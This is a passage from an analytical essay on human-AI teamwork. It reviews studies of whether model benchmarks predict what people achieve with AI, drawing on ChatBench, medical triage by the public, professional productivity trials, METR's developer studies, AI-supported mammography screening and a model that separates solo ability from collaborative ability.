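Experiments in the meta-analyses differ just as much. For synergy, I², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain, was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. The 2026 confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18 is for the average effect, and individual experiments spread much more widely. With 54 experiments, an interval of that width implies that their true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. If those effects follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the experiments had positive synergy.

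In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model and a conventional ordering algorithm scored 0.534 on average. This was about 10% above the 0.484 of the better of two alternatives, a person using the algorithm and a language model using it. The "human alone" in this comparison therefore had the algorithm's help.

An average gain may be a poor guide to the next case, and medicine provides an extreme example. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined two studies and found that clinicians with a language model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.1 points. The prediction interval, which estimates the result of a similar new study, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Much of that width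 comes from having only two studies, but a hospital relying on them would still face that uncertainty.

A pair with negative synergy can still be a reasonable choice for a manager. Researchers identify the better partner after scoring both, but a manager often has to choose before knowing which is better. In the hotel-review experiment, a manager who tossed a coin to assign the work to a person or the AI could expect 64% accuracy, the average of their separate scores of 55% and 73%. The pair reached 69%, which was less accurate than the better partner but more accurate than the coin toss would be on average.

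A manager who knows that the AI is more accurate may still want a person there to prevent rare but serious errors. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, a referee argued that people would keep supervising AI for this reason, because even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Many of the paper's experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they can't show how often people prevented such errors.

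## Do model benchmarks predict what people achieve with AI?

Benchmarks would be a fair substitute for the scores of human-AI teams if people did better work with the models that score higher alone. The strong form of this claim is that a model's score on a question or type of task predicts how well people will do on it with the model's help. A weaker form is that benchmarks correctly rank models by how well people do with them, even if they don't show the size of the difference. Anyone who wants to replace benchmarks with team tests needs separate evidence that team scores better predict results in use, because benchmarks could predict those results poorly and team scores could do no better.

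### The same questions with and without a user

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, into *ChatBench*, a test of human-AI pairs. They chose 396 questions, of which 228 were in mathematics, 84 in physics and 84 about moral scenarios. In the main experiment, whose data Kong and colleagues reanalysed, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or Llama, without being told which. About half tried each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot, and the others went straight to it. Workers could write to the chatbot however they liked, and earned ten cents for each right answer.

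The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times with no person involved, in two formats. In the letter-only format, which many public leaderboards use, the model must reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it receives the question and the options without further instructions and can reason before answering, as it would for a user.

Chang and colleagues compared AI-alone and joint accuracy for the ten combinations of model and subject area (they counted elementary, high school and college mathematics separately). Letter-only scores differed from the joint score by 21 percentage points on average, and free-text scores differed by 10. About half of the benchmark's error therefore came from having the models answer with only a letter, which is not how people typically use them. A developer could fix this without recruiting participants.

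Even free-text scores predicted results on individual questions poorly. The correlation between AI-alone and joint accuracy was about .45, which means they shared only about 20% of their variance. Each question had few human answers, and the resulting noise lowers any correlation. But Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would still have been at least .88 if users' accuracy had followed the same pattern as the model's. AI-alone accuracy was even worse at predicting how much the AI would improve a person's accuracy on a question, with a correlation of about .27. A formula that combined the solo human and AI-alone scores did better, with a correlation of .55 for workers who answered first and .63 for those who went straight to the chatbot.

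The difference between the models also shrank when people used them. In free-text tests, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who answered before consulting it, or about a third and a fifth of its lead in the tests. The benchmark still ranked the models correctly, but a company might reasonably decide that 5 points don't justify the cost of the larger model.

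### What went wrong in the conversations

A benchmark assumes that the user enters the full question and accepts the model's answer. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations and found that only 34% followed this pattern.

More than 300 conversations ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the same questions correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user still got the question wrong. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. The user's first message differed substantially from the original question in 69% of these conversations. People often asked a related question that left out something the model needed, such as a number in a mathematics problem.

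Measures of appropriate reliance don't capture this kind of failure. RAIR measures how often people accept good advice, but a person who asks a bad question may never receive any. So a user could have a perfect RAIR and still do much worse than the model alone.

Users also sometimes reached the right answer on questions that a model got right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts. In nearly half of these conversations, the model itself had stated the right answer. The user's wording may have helped, although some of these must have been among the model's rare correct attempts. In others, the user picked the right option although the model never gave it, which happened more often with Llama.

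These opposite effects explain why the gap between the models narrowed. GPT-4o, the stronger model, got more questions right on its own, so badly worded questions from users could lead it to lose more correct answers. Llama made more mistakes that users could correct. Users working with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate than the model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

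The chatbots were still helpful. When workers answered before consulting the AI, 54% of their wrong answers became right afterward, and only 10% of their right answers became wrong. But the benchmark was a poor guide to how much the chatbots would help and where.

The researchers also gave the workers a complete, well-written question that they could paste into the chat. Most users have to work out the question themselves, so benchmarks may predict people's results even less well outside the experiment.

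### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 British adults each read up to two scenarios written as if the reader were ill. The scenarios included details of daily life and medical history, so participants had to decide what was relevant. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

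The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the web or went to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: right level of care | Alone: named a relevant condition | Mentioned a relevant condition to the user |
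|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, a significant difference. Participants with a model chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and none of the three model groups differed significantly from the control group. The 16-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3 in choosing the level of care gave the people using them practically no benefit.

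Accuracy at identifying conditions fell in two stages. Alone, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with a participant, they did so about 69% of the time, often because the participant hadn't described all the symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers less than half as often as the models had in conversation. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

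The marking rule may exaggerate the gap between 95% and 34.5%. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more when working alone had a better chance of including a relevant one. That advantage can't explain the results for the level of care, where everyone had to pick one option, or why the control group did better at naming conditions under the same rule.

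Bean and colleagues then checked whether a standard benchmark could have predicted the results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, that concerned the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly exceeded the 60% that a human needs to pass. Their scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did on the matching scenarios, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% went with a participant score below 20%. (Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than the real participants and were at best weakly predictive of them.)

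The study clearly shows that a pass mark on MedQA doesn't mean people will get good advice, but its evidence on whether MedQA scores correlate with people's results is weaker. Each model had only ten scenarios, so a correlation would have to exceed about .63 to be statistically significant. Some of the MedQA scores were also very noisy, because only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The study therefore can't rule out that MedQA scores help predict which scenarios people will find hard.

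The participants used the models between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the public would do better with them. A model that asked about missing symptoms might prevent many of the failures in the transcripts, but neither MedQA nor a test that gives the model the whole scenario would measure that improvement.

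### Do professionals do better with stronger models?

The main evidence that benchmarks predict what people achieve with AI comes from two experiments on professionals. These compared models by training computation or release date rather than by benchmark score, but models trained with more computation generally score higher on benchmarks.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. Translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in a model's training computation. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. With 13 models, the study is a much better test of how well benchmarks rank models than ChatBench, which had two. Its results support the benchmarks, since translators worked faster and better with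 stronger models.

Merali (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants did tasks such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing the results of a marketing test, again with one of 13 models or no model. Experienced professionals graded the work out of seven. Task time fell by about 8% for each year of progress in the models (p ≈ .04).

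That 8% may overstate the benefit of newer models. The analysis counts months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and assigns people without AI to month zero, as if they had used a model from that date. The time people save by having any model at all can therefore be counted as progress between models. When Merali related task time to training computation instead, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with about 6% less time, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ .31).

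The results for quality contradict those for the translators. Merali compared people, models and pairs on the self-contained analytical tasks:

| | AI alone | Person with that AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

People without AI averaged 3.5. The models' own grades rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in training computation, but the grades of people using them didn't rise (p ≈ .85). Synergy therefore fell from roughly +0.6 or more with the weaker models to between −0.7 and −1.7 with the strongest. Choosing the strongest model over the weakest would have improved the work only if people had submitted its answers unchanged.

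Merali concludes that users limit what a strong model can achieve, because they settle for a fixed standard of work. The pay may have encouraged this. Participants received a flat fee for acceptable work and double that for a grade of 5 or more. A 7 therefore earned no more than a 5, and finishing quickly raised their hourly pay. But the average grade was below 5, so many participants missed a bonus they could have earned by submitting a strong model's draft unchanged. They may not have recognised how good the draft was, or may hardly have used the chatbot. On average, they rated their use of it at only 3.6 out of 5.

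The two experiments differ in profession, tasks and models, so they can't show why stronger models improved the translators' grades but not the consultants'. But they show that a benchmark may rank models correctly for one outcome and not for another, even in the same group of people. A firm that wants faster work has some reason to buy the stronger model even if it doesn't improve quality.

### Newer models, near-equal scores

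Tests from 2026 cover newer models but provide little evidence about human partners. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), each of 26 three-person teams estimated the probability of ten events. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had one of four language models. A team's score was the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 4, and a team that always says 50% scores 25.

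According to the paper's title, team members' knowledge and skills predicted their team's accuracy, but the model's benchmark scores didn't. The conclusion about benchmarks is very uncertain because there were only four models, and so only four benchmark scores. Each model was used by just three or four teams, so one unusually good team could change a model's rank. Even across all 14 teams, a correlation would have to exceed .53 to be statistically significant.

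Wu and colleagues tested models as members of AI-only teams and found much stronger support for benchmarks. Across 17 models, the teamwork score correlated at .92 (95% interval .87 to .97) with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and work with software tools. The correlation was .85 among the ten models that had the same reasoning setting in the index and the teamwork test. A task counted only if the model could solve it alone, so stronger models didn't score higher simply because they could solve more of the problems.

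A correlation of .92 is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but buyers usually choose between models with similar scores. The index leaves 15% of the variance in teamwork scores unexplained, and the standard deviation of this unexplained part is about 39% of the standard deviation of the teamwork scores. Among models with similar index scores, the unexplained part accounts for most of their ranking in teamwork. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score of the 17 models but ranked fourth as a teammate.

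The correlation could be much lower with human partners. An AI teammate in these tests writes out its part of the problem fluently, while many participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out symptoms. Benchmarks probably predict teamwork best when the partner behaves most like another model.

### Experienced programmers at work

Programming has some of the most developed benchmarks, and researchers have also measured how AI affects programmers' ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could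 use AI tools for it. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading models of early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. Machine learning specialists had predicted savings of 38%, and economics specialists 39%. The developers were wrong even about whether the tools had helped, so their opinions can't replace a measured joint score.

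Becker and colleagues see the result as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. Coding benchmarks typically use self-contained problems that require little background knowledge, and score answers automatically. The developers' projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict rules about tests, documentation and style. Preliminary tests suggested that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out the tests or documentation. Such work might pass an automatic check of whether the program runs, but a project's maintainers would send it back. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the AI's code.

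How much AI helps also depends on the ability of the person using it. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. The same tool could plausibly have saved time for a newcomer to the project. A benchmark score can't reflect that difference because it is the same no matter who uses the tool.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The models' benchmark scores had risen between the trials and the estimates moved in the expected direction, but both intervals include zero.

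METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. This problem will affect any measure of augmentation as AI improves, because researchers need a score for people working without AI, and people become less willing to work that way.

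Other evidence from 2026 points to larger gains but is hard to quantify. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have taken without AI. Days of work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

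### Breast screening, where the outcome is a missed cancer

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured human-AI teams by an outcome that matters to patients. Normally, two radiologists read every breast X-ray. In the trial's AI group, a program decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The table also includes detection rates from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

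| | Standard double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The AI group needed 44% fewer radiologist readings.

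The trial's main aim was to show that AI didn't lead to more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the requirement that any increase be smaller than 20%, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness.

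Sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the additional detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.4%. Most of the rise in sensitivity could therefore occur even if no interval cancers were prevented. None of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on mortality is still unknown.

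Could the accuracy of AI alone have predicted these results? Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI reading scans by itself. They used AUC, the probability that the AI gives a scan with cancer a higher score than one without. The average AUC was .89, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from .73 to .96. They conclude that a screening programme can't rely on the average and has to test the system locally.

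In the nine studies with enough detail, AI alone had an average sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that specificity, it would wrongly flag about 76 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in both groups of MASAI. The comparison is rough because the studies used different systems and populations. Those figures alone would probably have led someone to expect AI to make screening worse, but the radiologists who worked with it found more cancers with no more false alarms. The opposite happened with the public's medical questions, where the AI-alone score greatly overestimated how well people would do with AI.

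One likely reason for the difference is that a mammography program receives the same image whatever the radiologist does, while a chatbot depends on what the user tells it. Much of the loss in ChatBench and in Bean and colleagues' experiment came from what users told the chatbot. Sánchez's review fits this explanation. AI helped doctors in well-defined detection tasks, including colonoscopy. In one colonoscopy trial, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI. AI did not significantly help with open-ended diagnosis, although the only randomised evidence was the trial with 50 physicians.

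How a clinic uses AI matters even when the task is to read a fixed image. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the benefits depend on which AI tool a clinic uses and how it fits into the screening process. MASAI found a 29% gain in detection, but when Ciurescu and colleagues pooled it with two other prospective trials, the detection rate with AI was 1.13 times that of standard reading, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. A hospital that introduces AI therefore can't assume it will match MASAI's gain.

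### Would a team score predict better?

Tests of human-AI teams include steps that benchmarks leave out: describing the problem, questioning the model and deciding what to do with its answer. This is a good reason to expect team tests to predict results in use better, but no published study appears to have checked. A direct test would need scores for the AI alone and for human-AI teams across a range of models, and then a measure of what other people achieved with the same models at work. MASAI and the METR trials measured people at work but had no earlier team scores to compare with the results. ChatBench and the study by Bean and colleagues found that benchmark scores differ from team scores, but neither followed people into later use.

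The nearest evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who trained a simulated user on their workers' real conversations and had it predict joint accuracy on new questions. For GPT-4o, its predictions correlated with the real results at .63, compared with .49 for the free-text benchmark. For Llama, the correlation rose only from .61 to .65. Data from real pairs therefore helped somewhat, though the workers, models and type of question all stayed the same.

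A human-AI team's joint score doesn't always carry over, even to other questions of the same type. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people received fixed advice from an AI. They found that the pairs' advantage over their better member would hold for other questions about judging reviews, but not for other questions from the law school admission test.

Evidence on all-human and all-AI teams is more encouraging but less relevant. The c factor predicts how human groups do on a new task, with an average correlation of .26. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that measures of how models cooperate predict how well AI-only teams do in scientific work. It covers 41 models and accounts for their scores on three standard benchmarks, which is the right comparison for judging whether a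 team measure predicts anything the benchmarks don't. Nobody has yet made that comparison for teams that include people.

Tests that include human judgement don't always predict better. LMArena ranks models by which chat answers people prefer, but in the study by Wu and colleagues it correlated less well with teamwork (.76) than the capability index did (.92). This may be because people can like an answer without being able to use it.

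Team scores also have a practical weakness, because they are noisy. Chang and colleagues could run each model 50 times on every question, while 650 workers gave them only a handful of joint answers per question. Noise lowers a test's ability to predict anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from noise. Suppose a perfectly measured team score would correlate at .8 with results at work, and a perfectly measured benchmark at only .6. If the team test has a reliability of .5 and the benchmark .95, a buyer would see correlations of .57 and .58. The team test would measure the more relevant quality but predict no better until it had enough participants to reduce the noise.

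## Is working well with AI a separate ability?

Two people who use the same AI on the same questions often get different joint scores. One may know more about the subject, while the other may be better at getting useful answers from the AI and judging them. An ordinary knowledge test would measure only the first of these strengths. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann try to measure the two separately. They conclude that people have a collaborative ability distinct from their ability to solve problems alone.

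Their data come from ChatBench and consist of 11,008 answers that 667 workers gave, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama.

### A model with two abilities

ChatBench's workers didn't all answer the same questions, so Riedl and Weidmann use an item response model, from the same family as Rasch's, to separate people's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance of being right, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%. For each person and question,

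- Alone: log-odds = θ − β
- With AI: log-odds = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's solo ability and κ is their collaborative ability. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when they have the AI. A long calculation might have a high β and a strongly negative γ, because it is hard for people but easy for a chatbot. If θ is 0.5, κ is 1.5, β is 1 and γ is −0.5, the person has a 38% chance of answering correctly alone and a 73% chance with the AI.

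Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the uplift from the joint process of a person and an AI working together. However, their main figures measure augmentation, because they compare people with AI to people without it. The gain was 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o, and the intervals overlapped. These figures include cases where the AI supplied the right answer and the person accepted it.

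### How different are the two abilities?

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether they needed both θ and κ by comparing their model with one that gave each person a single ability. The two-ability model was better at predicting held-out answers, by about five standard errors. But it might also predict better if AI merely made solo ability matter less, without any separate skill. In that case, the correlation between the two abilities would be close to 1, so the correlation is more informative than the model comparison.

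The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was .34 (95% interval .15 to .54), which would mean that solo ability accounts for only 12% of the variance in collaborative ability. But most people answered just three questions alone. Among those who answered six, which gives a better measure of solo ability, the correlation was .64 (.48 to .79), and the shared variance was 41%. Riedl and Weidmann use the top of that interval to conclude that at least 38% of the variance in collaborative ability is separate from solo ability.

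Even the .64 correlation may understate how closely the two abilities are related. Among people who completed two solo phases, ability estimates from the two phases correlated at .82 (.61 to .98), although both were supposed to measure the same thing. The gap between .64 and .82 is much smaller than the gap between .34 and 1, and the intervals for .64 and .82 overlap. The data favour two related abilities, but they don't support the idea that skill in a subject is a poor predictor of how well someone will do with AI.

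People's abilities also differed less when they had AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that the spread shrank by 59%, but that is the drop in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as ability, fell by about 35%.

### What each ability is worth

Collaborative ability κ includes whatever a person's solo ability contributes to the joint work. Riedl and Weidmann therefore use a further model to isolate the part of κ that solo ability can't predict, which I call separate collaborative skill.

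Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla face questions of average difficulty. Ben has one unit more solo ability than Anna. Carla has the same solo ability as Anna but one standard deviation more separate collaborative skill. The model estimates that Ben's extra unit is worth 1.00 log-odds when he works alone but only 0.46 (0.24 to 0.77) with AI, while Carla's extra skill is worth 0.65 (0.43 to 0.83) with AI. If Anna has a 50% chance of being right alone and a 75% chance with AI, the results are:

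| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 75% |
| Ben (more solo ability) | 73% | 83% |
| Carla (more collaborative skill) | 50% | 85% |

An employer who tested the three without AI would hire Ben, although Carla does slightly better with AI. The comparison is a little unfair to Ben, because a unit of solo ability isn't the same as a standard deviation. Estimates of the standard deviation of solo ability range from 0.85 to 1.18 units across different versions of the model, so one standard deviation would add 0.39 to 0.54 log-odds with AI. Both abilities matter, and we can't clearly tell from the data which matters more.

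Skill at working with AI, separate from solo ability, helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right, whereas the benefit of solo ability didn't depend on the AI's accuracy. This suggests that part of the skill is getting the AI to give answers it is capable of giving. However, letting the effects of both abilities vary with the AI's accuracy improved the statistical model's predictions by only slightly more than one standard error.

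### Did GPT-4o do better with a person or without one?

Riedl and Weidmann report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues, who collected the data, found that GPT-4o alone did better in mathematics. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the results differ because the two analyses used different scores for GPT-4o alone.

The 71% and 39% that Riedl and Weidmann give for GPT-4o and Llama match ChatBench's letter-only scores, whereas Chang and colleagues emphasise the free-text scores, for which the models could reason before answering. The table averages their results over all 396 questions:

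| | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Person with AI | 78% | 69–73% |
| Synergy, using letter-only score | +7 | +8 to +12 |
| Synergy, using free-text score | −9 | +5 to +9 |

The free-text score is the better baseline because the workers' chatbot could also write out its reasoning. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to answer with a letter and 85% in free text, while workers using it scored 70% to 73%. The exception was moral scenarios, where GPT-4o scored 80% with a letter and 72% in free text, and workers using it scored 78% to 79%.

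The choice of baseline also affects what the study implies about benchmarks. Riedl and Weidmann write that a 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points once people used them, and that a model that fails most questions alone can be nearly as good a collaborator as a stronger one. When the models answered in free text rather than with only a letter, the gap between them was 23 points and Llama got most questions right. People still narrowed the gap considerably, but Llama was a much stronger partner than its letter-only score suggests.

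### Did people just copy the AI?

If people just copied the AI, they wouldn't improve on questions it gets wrong, and differences in collaborative ability would mostly reflect how often they copied. Riedl and Weidmann split the questions by whether the AI got them right in more than half of its solo attempts. People improved by 1.40 log-odds on the questions the AI usually got right and by 0.80 (0.59 to 1.01) on the others. The people who gained most on one set also tended to gain most on the other (r = .80).

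This test also uses the letter-only scores. GPT-4o must have been able to solve many of the "unsolvable" questions once it wrote out its reasoning, as the high school mathematics results show. A worker could copy the right answer from the chat, and the analysis would count it as a gain on a question the AI couldn't solve. If people were often doing the same thing on both sets of questions, we would also expect the strong correlation found between them.

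Another test avoids this problem by using free-text scores, in cases where the person and the AI each had less than a 50% chance of being right alone. Pairs did 4.6 percentage points better (0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always deferring to whichever partner was more likely to be right on that question. People whose separate collaborative skill was one standard deviation higher also exceeded the selection ceiling, by an estimated 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5).

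This is the study's best evidence that conversation can produce answers neither partner would have reached alone, although the lower end of the second interval is barely above zero. The ceiling is also based on only one attempt by the AI, so a person could exceed it by asking again and recognising the right answer, without contributing any of the solution.

People also showed some judgement about when to follow the AI. Riedl and Weidmann examined 1,395 cases where a worker answered before consulting the AI and only one of them was right. They added the rate at which workers kept their own right answers to the rate at which they switched to the AI's right answers. These rates correspond to RSR and RAIR. They would add up to 1 for someone whose choices didn't depend on who was right, whether that person always copied, never copied or tossed a coin. The workers' rates added up to 1.47. The exact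 figure is uncertain because the letter-only scores again stand in for what the AI actually told the workers, but blind copying is unlikely to produce it.

### When people can't talk to the AI

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied their approach to the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, in which people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't ask it questions. Of the 1,621 people, 283 worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, before giving their own.

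| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Person with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Augmentation when the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Augmentation when the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

The pairs showed synergy on all three tasks, but people with the AI's advice did worse than people alone on all 23 questions the AI got wrong. The pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the synergy they would have had if they had taken the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answered as people did alone.

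A pair's score in this setting therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right. For book reviews, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right 63% of the time instead of 84% and people reacted to its advice in the same way. A company that tested its staff with an accurate AI could get a very different result after switching to a less accurate one.

The reanalysis also separates judgement from deference. Judgement is how accurate a person is across questions the AI gets right and wrong. A deferential person does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. People varied in deference about half as much as in judgement on the book reviews, and nearly as much on the other two tasks. Two people with the same joint score may therefore differ greatly in how well they would cope with a less reliable AI. The original experimenters also found that explanations made people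 more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

Riedl and Weidmann treat these data as a negative control, a case where their method should find no gains from interaction. They infer that the gains in ChatBench on questions the AI couldn't solve come from conversation. But the two experiments define those questions differently. In the advice experiment, everyone saw a wrong answer, whereas in ChatBench the AI had done badly on a test where it answered with only a letter, and it may still have told the worker the right answer. The tasks and AI systems differed too. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give people the same questions and randomly assign them to chat with a model or receive a fixed answer from it.

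### Theory of mind in the prompts

In some studies, people with better theory of mind tend to make better members of human groups. To test whether the same holds with AI, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 read each worker's messages to the chatbot and score them from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Workers scored higher if they explained what they already knew (for example, that they were beginners in physics), asked whether the AI could be wrong, or greeted or thanked it. They scored lower if they asked for an answer without giving the question, or treated the chatbot like a search engine.

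People with higher theory of mind scores performed better with AI, and this association was 0.65 log-odds stronger than the one with solo performance (interval 0.02 to 1.26). The association with solo performance was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so the study doesn't rule out a link between theory of mind and solving problems alone. The difference between the two conditions was clearer under a narrower scoring rule that left out signs such as greetings. The scores correlated at .22 with the separate skill of working with AI, accounting for about 5% of the variance in that skill.

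The workers' scores also predicted the quality of the AI's responses, but their solo ability didn't. When a worker showed more theory of mind than usual on a question, the AI's response also tended to be better than usual. Riedl and Weidmann argue that a fixed trait, such as experience with chatbots, can't explain this variation within one person.

A simpler explanation is that clear prompts get better responses. A prompt that leaves out the question scores low for theory of mind and will usually get a poor answer, whatever its writer was thinking. Prompts that departed further from the original wording got worse responses. Chang and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so workers had to type the question out, and part of what looks like collaborative ability may be the willingness to do that. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for prompt length, distance from the original question and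 several features of the writing, and the association with theory of mind remained, but such controls can't capture everything that makes a prompt clear. GPT-4.1 also rated both the prompts and the responses, so its biases could have contributed to the association.

It is uncertain how well the scores measure theory of mind. Scores from different AI models mostly agreed, but human raters hardly agreed with one another (the reliability of a single rater was .13). Riedl and Weidmann report a reliability of .83 for the combined human ratings, which is what the standard formula gives for an average over all 32 raters. But each conversation had only about five ratings, for which the formula gives about .43. The workers also took no separate theory-of-mind test, such as Reading the Mind in the Eyes, to compare with the scores.

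Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't show that theory of mind causes better collaboration. An experiment could test this by training a random half of the participants to consider what information the AI has and what they need to give it. If these participants did better than the rest when working with AI but not when working alone, the case for causation would be much stronger.

### Would the ability carry over?

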